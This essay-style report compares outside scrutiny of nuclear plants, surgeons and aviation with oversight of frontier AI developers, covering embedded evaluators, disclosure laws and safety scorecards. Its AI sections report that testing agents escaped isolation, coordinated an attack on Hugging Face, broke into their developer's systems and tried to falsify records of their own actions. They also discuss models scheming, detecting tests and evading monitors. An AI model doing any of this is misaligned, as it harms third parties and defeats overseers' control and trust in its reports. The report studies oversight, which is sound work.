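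Reporters also favor explanations their readers will recognize, and these can be wrong. In the days after the Bhopal leak, some Indian newspapers reported that phosgene, known as a poison gas from the First World War, had killed the victims, but the tank had held methyl isocyanate. *Twenty Years On* argues that the confusion affected how doctors treated the survivors.

Local newspapers may hesitate to offend a big employer. Hazarika suspected this of papers in American towns where chemical companies controlled thousands of jobs. That makes the *Seattle Times*'s reporting on Boeing more impressive. Many towns no longer have a paper. PBS NewsHour reports that more than a third of American newspapers have disappeared over the past two decades. Johnson told the American Economic Association that workers' posts on social media might replace some of the lost publicity, but he called this a question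 for future research.

Finally, reporters rely on insiders who take most of the risk. Two of Keswani's sources had already lost their jobs, and the engineers who spoke to Gates stayed anonymous to protect theirs. In the fraud study, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed, while journalists who broke a big story often moved to better jobs. In health care, where a federal law lets whistleblowers keep a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Few safety laws offer whistleblowers a comparable reward.

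## When does outside pressure make an organization learn less?

The engineers who talked to reporters about Boeing withheld their names, and an organization that fears outsiders may withhold information too. Safety learning means finding errors and near misses, explaining them, and changing practice, which requires someone to admit that something went wrong. If the admission brings a fine, a lawsuit or a bad headline, managers may settle for a defensive response, which protects the organization from blame without making it safer.

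The risk that outside pressure will reduce learning seems greatest when outsiders judge an organization by something it can improve without becoming safer, such as its paperwork or a published death rate. The best evidence comes from studies of heart surgeons. Studies of nuclear plants are smaller and harder to interpret, but they show what a defensive response looks like at a hazardous site.

### How organizations protect themselves from blame

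The simplest defensive response is to do only what a rule requires. Rule writers cannot foresee the conditions at every site, and staff who only follow a rule may never ask what it was meant to prevent or whether it works at their plant.

Another is to write procedures in order to have something to show investigators. A procedure can also record what people learned from an error, and Diablo Canyon had a very good record while its stock of procedures grew. But when managers write one for investigators, they can report after the next accident that a worker broke it, and nobody asks why it was hard to follow.

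Nichols and Wildavsky observed in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) that the NRC's detailed specifications were at least politically defensible. The NRC could not say precisely how safe a reactor was, but it could point to everything it had required. Some requirements interfered with others. To protect pipes from earthquakes, plants installed snubbers, devices that anchor the pipes to the building. One NRC inspector complained that four snubbers had become 4,000 or 5,000. They block access for inspection and maintenance, and they hold the pipes so rigidly that everyday operation strains them more. Earthquakes get the public's attention, but heating and cooling stress the pipes far more often.

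Long lists of requirements also use up inspectors' time. An NRC section chief who had inspected two construction sites with 7,500 workers said he could not have looked at even 1% of the work. Wildavsky was a well-known critic of safety regulation, and he and Nichols give no example of an accident that snubbers caused. But the inspectors they quote had little reason to exaggerate.

Some organizations keep bad news out of writing because a lawyer suing them could use it, but written records also help engineers in different departments connect two failures. General Motors took about a decade to recall small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's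 lawyers did not want any. He found many other causes for the delay, but the missing notes may have contributed to it.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, distinguished two kinds of risk in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). The primary risk is the harm the work itself might do, and the secondary risk is to the reputation of the people doing it. When experts have to account for everything they do, he argued, they put more effort into managing the secondary risk by adding disclaimers, documenting their decisions and avoiding firm opinions. Often this does no harm, because the best way to protect a plant's reputation is to avoid accidents. The two aims conflict when hiding a fault, or blaming a contractor for it, is cheaper than fixing it. Power's essay does not measure how often that happens.

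### Thirteen nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident had followed similar trouble at another plant, so in September 1980 the NRC told newly licensed plants to set up an independent safety engineering group. Five full-time engineers would work at the plant, study incidents there and at similar plants, and report to someone off-site who was not responsible for producing power. The industry had not asked for these groups, each of which could cost more than half a million dollars a year.

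For *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (1988), Marcus and his team compared the written safety review arrangements of 24 plants with the NRC's standard text. The sample included all six plants licensed since the accident and 18 picked at random from the rest of the country's 72. The team then carried out 80 interviews at 13 of the 24. The interviews showed that the documents were often incomplete or inaccurate, so Marcus analyzed only the 13 plants where the team had done interviews.

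He called five of the plants rule-bound, because their arrangements matched the NRC's text almost exactly, and eight autonomous, because they had adapted the idea to their own circumstances. Some autonomous plants were building a new safety department under a vice president. Others added the five engineers to their existing quality assurance staff. Two older plants, which the requirement did not cover, set up a similar group because their managers thought they needed one.

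Two new plants copied the NRC's design, and on paper their groups were nearly identical to those at the two volunteer plants. But at the plants that copied, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. A plant manager there pointed to a huge stack of the group's recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how many he had acted on. At the volunteer plants, staff told the interviewers that the engineers knew what was possible and that managers promptly carried out their advice.

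| Average per plant | Rule-bound (5 plants) | Autonomous (8 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| All unsafe events reported in 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| All unsafe events reported in 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Significant events, 1982 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The rule-bound plants reported three times as many human errors. The difference in significant events, which are serious enough that the NRC may order a shutdown, was small and could easily be due to chance.

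### Did following the rules make the plants worse?

Marcus thinks that bad records led plants to copy the rules, and that copying the rules then made their records worse. The number of events at each plant in 1981, before the new arrangements took effect, correctly predicted which approach 11 of the 13 plants would take. He suggests that regulators interfere more at a plant with a bad record, and its managers feel that they must carry out every rule as written. The approach then predicted human errors in 1982, even after he allowed for the events of 1981 and, in separate calculations, for the plant's age and the utility's size, profits and debt. If he is right, the plants that most needed the reform benefited least from it.

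The first half of that argument is more convincing than the second. The NRC changed its definition of human error events between the two years, so Marcus could not check whether the rule-bound plants already had three times as many such events in 1981. Weak management could have produced both the errors and the copying. He also suggests that troubled plants would improve if regulators gave them more freedom, but he had not seen any regulator try it.

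Another problem with the counts is that plants report these events themselves, and some report more readily than others. Staff who follow every rule to the letter may also report trivial events that staff elsewhere would ignore, which would make their plant look worse than it was. Still, the total number of reported events rose by 18% at the rule-bound plants and fell by 8% at the autonomous ones, which is at least what Marcus's explanation would predict.

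### A good plant that began to resemble a bad one

In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols followed two plants in more depth and gave them invented names. Both plants had the same type of reactor and started up at about the same time. Industry experts considered one world class in the 1980s, and the other was among the most troubled in the country. Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 managers and staff at the two plants in 1992 and 1994.

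At the troubled plant, a safety incident typically brought in consultants, new executives and a reorganization. Managers bought one improvement program after another and seldom followed through. At one point they had to make nearly 1,000 changes to procedures, and they developed "procedures on how to write procedures". Some known faults still went unfixed. During one shutdown, equipment in a reactor was severely damaged after an operator's mistake. Earlier studies had warned that an operator could make that mistake, and key backup systems did not work. The plant had already committed to dealing with these problems.

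The good plant preferred to find its own problems. When one came up, managers appointed a team from several departments, and up to 100 people had to read its report. Then the owner cut the budget while the equipment and the workforce were aging. After an employee took an action without a second person checking it, the NRC wanted more control over staff. The managers resisted harsh discipline because they relied on employees to report problems and expected blame to destroy that trust. But they added supervision, paperwork and checks on whether people followed procedures, and the plant came to look more like the troubled one.

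The NRC was probably only part of the reason. Marcus and Nichols mainly blame the budget cuts, and experienced staff were leaving at the same time. The plant's own review also concluded that it had given employees too much freedom with too little supervision, so the NRC's criticism may have been justified.

Pressure can also bring money to plants that need it, so a plant that is defensive toward its regulator can still improve its equipment. Marcus and Nichols cite a federal study of operating and maintenance spending in the late 1980s. Plants on the NRC's watch list, which it suspected of having the worst safety problems, increased their spending by 77%, while other plants increased theirs by 36%. Significant events across the industry fell between 1985 and 1988 as spending grew.

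### Surgeons who turned away sick patients

From December 1990, New York published how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital. Two years later it began naming individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania started a similar scheme. The figures took account of how sick the patients were. Supporters of these report cards expected patients to choose better surgeons and surgeons to improve.

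Surgeons could also improve their figures by refusing risky patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why they might. Surgeons can see signs of danger in a patient that the state's database lacks, so the adjustment for sickness is never complete. Weak surgeons can hide their weakness by treating only healthier patients, on whom they do almost as well as anyone. Finally, surgeons who perform few operations can fall to the bottom of the ranking after a couple of unlucky deaths.

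A hospital's published death rate can fall even as more of its patients die. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 heart patients, 800 of them fairly healthy and 200 very sick. Surgery kills 2% of the healthier group and 10% of the sicker group, for a total of 36 deaths, or 3.6%. If the hospital stops operating on the sicker group, its published death rate falls to 2%, or 16 deaths among 800 patients. But if 20% of the sicker group die without surgery, that adds 40 deaths, and the total rises from 36 to 56.

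A study of only the patients who had surgery would miss those deaths. Dranove and colleagues therefore looked at about 1.77 million elderly Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on couldn't affect who was in this group. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

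After the report cards came out, more heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but showed no clear change under another. The death rate among patients who had surgery fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had found similar declines and credited better care, while Dranove and colleagues attribute them to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

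In an earlier survey, 63% of surgeons likewise reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards. The study by Dranove and colleagues covers only two states and the first few years, before hospitals had much time to improve. They found one benefit, that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, but still concluded that the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

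Almost anyone who publishes a score can drop the hard cases. A company that reports safety tests of its AI models, for example, could leave out the tests it expects the models to fail. Better adjustment for difficulty helps, but outsiders can only adjust for what they can see.

### The case for confidential channels

If publicity makes people hide errors, one solution is to let them report in confidence. Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

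The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn airlines and airports about hazards, and publish many of the reports in a public database. In return, the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how common an error is, but they can reveal hazards that no one had noticed.

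The nuclear industry's system is more private. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island, sends teams to review each plant every couple of years. It reports the results to the utility but does not publish them. It also gathers reports on significant events, which depend on plant employees speaking candidly, and shares them with its members and the NRC on condition that the recipients do not pass them on.

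In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for the event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the lawsuit lasted eight years. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that commercial information a company volunteers to the government is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The majority reasoned that people would probably stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidences.

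Only the event reports were at issue, but the same test would presumably protect a plant review that a utility volunteered to the NRC. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after Supreme Court's Ruling*. In 2019 the Court adopted its own test, under which commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

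The courts never established whether secrecy made the nuclear workers more candid. In 1991 a panel of the appeals court asked for testimony from ordinary employees on this question, but the full court threw out the panel's decision and wrote that the harm from disclosure was "a matter of common sense". The full court may well be right, but testimony would have been more useful to anyone designing a reporting system.

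### What secrecy takes away

Managers at Diablo Canyon admitted errors partly because an inspector might find them anyway. A utility can ignore a confidential review with few consequences if outsiders never learn what it found. In a related complaint, the Critical Mass group alleged that the NRC had planned to make plants report much more, but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The court's majority replied that the law does not oblige an agency to collect information in the way that makes the most of it public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in her dissent that companies could now make information confidential merely by withholding it long enough to show that they customarily did so.

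The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports the objection. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO criticized the plant privately for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and the utility's top executives soon left. INPO's private criticism seems to have worked much better once the NRC had acted in public.

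A blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), concludes from two economic studies that report cards improve quality and make surgeons choosier about patients only when the report cards are public. This support is thin, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Secrecy probably removes much of the benefit of scrutiny along with the harm.

Aviation avoids some of this trade-off by hiding who made the mistake while publishing what happened. INPO kept both from the public. Publishing anonymous reports is harder in the nuclear industry because it has so few plants that readers could often guess which one a report described. But an anonymous report published a year late would still give outsiders more information than no report.

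### How to tell learning from defense

An observer usually can't read managers' minds, but can look at what happens after bad news arrives.

| Where to look | Suggests learning | Suggests defense |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff's recommendations | Managers act on them or explain why not | Most go unanswered |
| A new outside rule | Staff can explain its purpose and have fitted it to their site | The paperwork matches the rule and daily work stays the same |
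| A fault the organization promised to fix | The fix is in place and someone has tested it | The same fault causes another incident |
| A better published score | Results improve for difficult cases too | The difficult cases have disappeared |
| Records of safety meetings | They include disagreements and bad results | Few exist, or they contain only good news |

The table omits the number of reported errors because a change in that number can be a good or a bad sign. A fall may mean that the work has become safer, or that employees report less after seeing a colleague punished for reporting. A rise in minor reports is often encouraging, especially if serious events are not rising too.

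Even the better signs can mislead an observer who sees only a few of them. The troubled plant that Marcus and Nichols studied had new leadership, new programs and many new procedures, which might have impressed an outsider reading its announcements. The outsider would have learned more by asking what had happened to the warnings the plant already had.

Most of these signs are hard to see from outside. The two plants that copied the NRC's safety group had the right documents, and Marcus learned about the parking lot and the stack of paper only by going there. His team got in because the NRC arranged the visit.

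## What can outsiders see of a frontier AI developer's internal work?

Until March 2026, no outsider had examined a frontier AI developer on site the way Marcus's team examined the nuclear plants. Outsiders can study these companies' products in great detail, but they know far less about how the companies train their models and use them in-house. Most of what they do know comes from the companies themselves. This gap matters because one of the most serious AI accidents so far, in July 2026, began in an internal test at OpenAI.

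### Seven layers

| Layer | What outsiders see | Who decides what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whatever users can get it to do | Mostly the users |
| System card | The developer's account of a new model's tests and safeguards | The developer, above a legal minimum |
| Safety framework | The developer's plans for handling dangerous abilities | The developer, above a legal minimum |
| Outside testers' results | Reports on particular models | The tester and the developer, which grants the access |
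| Incident reports | Accounts of some accidents | The developer, unless a victim or an employee speaks first |
| Internal deployment | Scattered remarks and a few outside reviews | The developer, though governments get private summaries |
| Training | Very little | The developer |

Even the public product takes skill to test, though outsiders can keep questioning it without the company's permission. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, a leading developer, argued that single questions may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

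Companies write their own system cards and safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, mostly by choice. A company can publish an accurate figure that leaves out what matters. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal agents, which are AI models that work through tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the July accident.

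Outside testers add an independent view, but usually on the developer's terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments use only public information and products. A developer that shares private information can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the testers publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, illustrates testers' dependence on developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

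Governments have no guaranteed access either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release but could not check the final version of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

Incidents sometimes become public because another organization notices them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a less observant company, outsiders might have heard about it much later.

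Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that to judge it, outsiders would need to know which tasks the models do, whether a model typically works for seconds or for days without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies volunteer some of this. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used its Mythos Preview model late in the model's development and that it made them about four times as productive on average. OpenAI has said that researchers used its coding agent to monitor and debug a training run. These remarks show that internal use is extensive, but outsiders cannot tell from them how well the companies supervise it.

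Training is the part of a developer's work that outsiders can see least. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in 8% of the training episodes in one process had made a model's rewards depend partly on what it wrote in its private reasoning. This could teach a model to make its reasoning look good, and the company relies on that reasoning to spot bad intentions. It's hard to see how anyone outside Anthropic could have found the error.

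Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. A full public description of a monitoring system would also reveal to attackers what it misses. But a company can use the same argument to withhold information that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders who can't see it can't tell which kind it is.

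### Why outside tests miss internal use

An outside tester usually works with a model by sending it text and reading its replies. This can reveal a lot about what the model can do and how easily a customer could misuse it. But it doesn't show how dangerous the model is when used inside the company, which depends on which files and machines it can reach, who monitors its use, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. Similarly, a laboratory test of a valve can't show whether a plant's staff installed it properly or respond to its warning light.

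The July accident shows how much a developer's internal use of a model can differ from what outsiders can test. On June 26, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than three weeks later, copies of the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests for these copies in order to measure how well its models could hack. METR later judged that the filters would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions. A tester using the public version would have encountered those filters.

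Those copies made up about 5% of the attackers, or roughly 35 of 700. Nearly all the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would never have covered it. The agents also worked together, in a test that launched tens of thousands of them at once. An outsider questioning one copy at a time would be unlikely to see this.

Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release, when a model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo has also warned that a model can become more inclined to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, during training and then learn to hide this tendency. Models increasingly recognize when they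 are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has made testing before release less reliable.

A developer could in theory build a copy of its internal system for testers to examine remotely, but Charnock and colleagues argue that testers would have trouble confirming that the copy matched the original, and that the developer would have to keep updating it. They propose embedded assessments instead, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

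### Three weeks at Anthropic

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents. He found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, including some kinds of agent activity that the monitors did not cover. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is strong evidence that access mattered. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the most serious findings.

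One person working for three weeks could examine only a small part of the company. METR's published account does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, so readers cannot tell how well staff would respond, or whether they would respond at all. METR made only one visit, with a second tentatively planned, and described no procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had declined to fix it.

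METR published its first account on March 26 and included more in a wider risk report in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a long questionnaire for that report. None of them had the right to approve the text, but METR removed some supporting context without marking every removal.

Anthropic also chose to invite METR, just as the safe organizations that the Berkeley researchers studied had let them in. A company that expects embarrassing results can decline, so the findings may be more favorable than those from a randomly chosen developer.

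### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed the accident. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over several days. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and a third investigator from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They arrived on July 29 for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to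 one another, along with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's staff also answered their questions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

Their access still fell well short of what METR had recommended. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators of such an incident should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete records and could ask questions. They could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, earlier incidents during training, the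 company's investigation and its planned fixes.

The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long records in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not catch right away. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

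OpenAI had agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information from the report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

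METR was also unusually frank about the pressure it felt not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls" as it drafted and edited the report. It stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them. But unlike METR, a nuclear inspector doesn't have to worry that a harsh report will prevent future inspections.

METR and Redwood reported their third assessment on October 22. One employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and they again found new vulnerabilities.

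### Have the promised evaluators started work?

These visits led to promises of more permanent access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access" too.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team of evaluators from METR had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes the arrangement. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. They can't see customer data, communications with lawyers or the design of the models, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify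 it. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can insist on cutting passages in a few narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. By November 5, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing it presented as the embedded team's findings.

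OpenAI has moved more slowly and offered less. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read messages on the company's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

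OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise. He seems to be right so far. No findings from this first phase seem to have appeared yet.

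The rule about unapproved employees may matter more than the missing messages. In the earlier example of a manager deciding whether to report an error, extra watchers helped only if they had separate sources of information. Four organizations that speak only to people OpenAI has chosen may learn much the same things. An engineer who could talk to them privately would be a separate source, but is unlikely to come forward if the company must be told first.

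Google DeepMind has tried a different arrangement. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute, carried out an unpaid audit there. The audit used a secure computing environment that lets an auditor answer agreed questions about private data without receiving all of it. This protects secrets better than having the auditor work in the developer's office, but the auditor is also less likely to overhear something unexpected.

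### What the law makes developers disclose

Embedded assessments are voluntary. Three sets of rules require or request disclosure, but only one of the two state laws was in force in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In use since 2025; companies choose whether to sign |
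| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| What only the government gets | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 72 hours; periodic reports | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents |
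| What the developer keeps | Agent logs, test records and most details of internal use | Much the same | Much the same |

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and signing the voluntary EU code is the simplest way to show compliance. New York's legislature revised RAISE in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date RAISE takes effect.

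SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company must publish a report when it makes a new model available to others, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only in-house, such as the research model in the July attack.

The quarterly summary covers internal use, which makes it the most relevant disclosure in any of these rules. The company carries out the assessment, writes the summary itself and sends it to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. SB 53 provides no inspectors to check it. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times more.

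It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July attack. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that this fits the definition, or that it doesn't because the agents were taking a hacking test and posed no catastrophic risk.

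The EU code's formal requirements are more detailed. Its signatories must describe to the EU's AI Office how they use a model in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. They must also give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. But as Charnock and colleagues note in the paper on internal deployments, neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose or make public. A table showing how many hours a company's agents ran unsupervised would help an outsider judge the danger, but the company could satisfy a general requirement with a paragraph about "coding assistance" that would not. Illinois goes further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

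### Seven weeks at the top

Even an honest and detailed report can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the top place on its index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At Epoch's pace, the lead would change nearly twice in those 13 weeks. The table applies the same pace to other outside reviews, including nuclear ones.

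| Review | Length | Changes of leader in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI investigation, from first visit to published report | 4 weeks | 0.6 |
| Time to file a petition against a nuclear license | 60 days | 1.2 |
| One quarter between outside reports on an AI developer | 13 weeks | 1.9 |
| Contested nuclear hearing under the 2026 rule | 11 to 13.5 months | 7 to 8 |
| Deadline for the NRC to decide on a new reactor | 18 months | 11 |

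Even the intervenor's 60 days is longer than the typical leading AI model stays in the lead. By the end of an 18-month review, 11 newer models might have taken the lead. The nuclear schedule makes more sense for a reactor, because the design the NRC approves is more or less the one the operator will run for decades.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because the lead passes between several companies and each replaces its own best model less often than every seven weeks. A better model from Google does not make an outside report on Anthropic useless. The comparison also understates the problem, because the index tracks publicly available models, while a company may change its internal models, permissions and monitoring at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

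They suggest choosing the type of review by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors could study a company's management and safety culture thoroughly from time to time, look again after a major release or accident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily. A quarterly report could cover questions whose answers outlast a single model, such as who has the authority to stop a training run, or whether managers fixed the faults identified in the previous report.

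Evaluators who work on site could also save time after an accident. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, and then had to learn how its systems worked while the deadline approached. A resident team with access already agreed could have started the same day.

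## Who watches AI developers from civil society and the press, and what stops them?

Most people who watch AI companies will never work inside one. Nonprofits grade the companies' safety practices, campaigners compare promises with conduct, researchers test the products, and reporters publish what employees tell them. They don't need the companies' permission, but most of them rely on the same few public documents and leaks. A leaked document about a specific practice has sometimes led a company to change it within days, while grades have had much less visible effect.

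### Scoring the companies

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, such as bug bounties and whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

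Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for "existential safety", meaning plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Five answered, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. For everything else the index relies mainly on public material. The institute says it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The index leaves out some important practices, such as spending to protect models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Two of the 37 indicators measure a company's attitude to the institute's own projects. One is whether the company answered the survey, and the other is whether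 it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies only on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported the drop in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), noting that the criteria had changed between editions. This third edition of the index was still the latest in October 2026.

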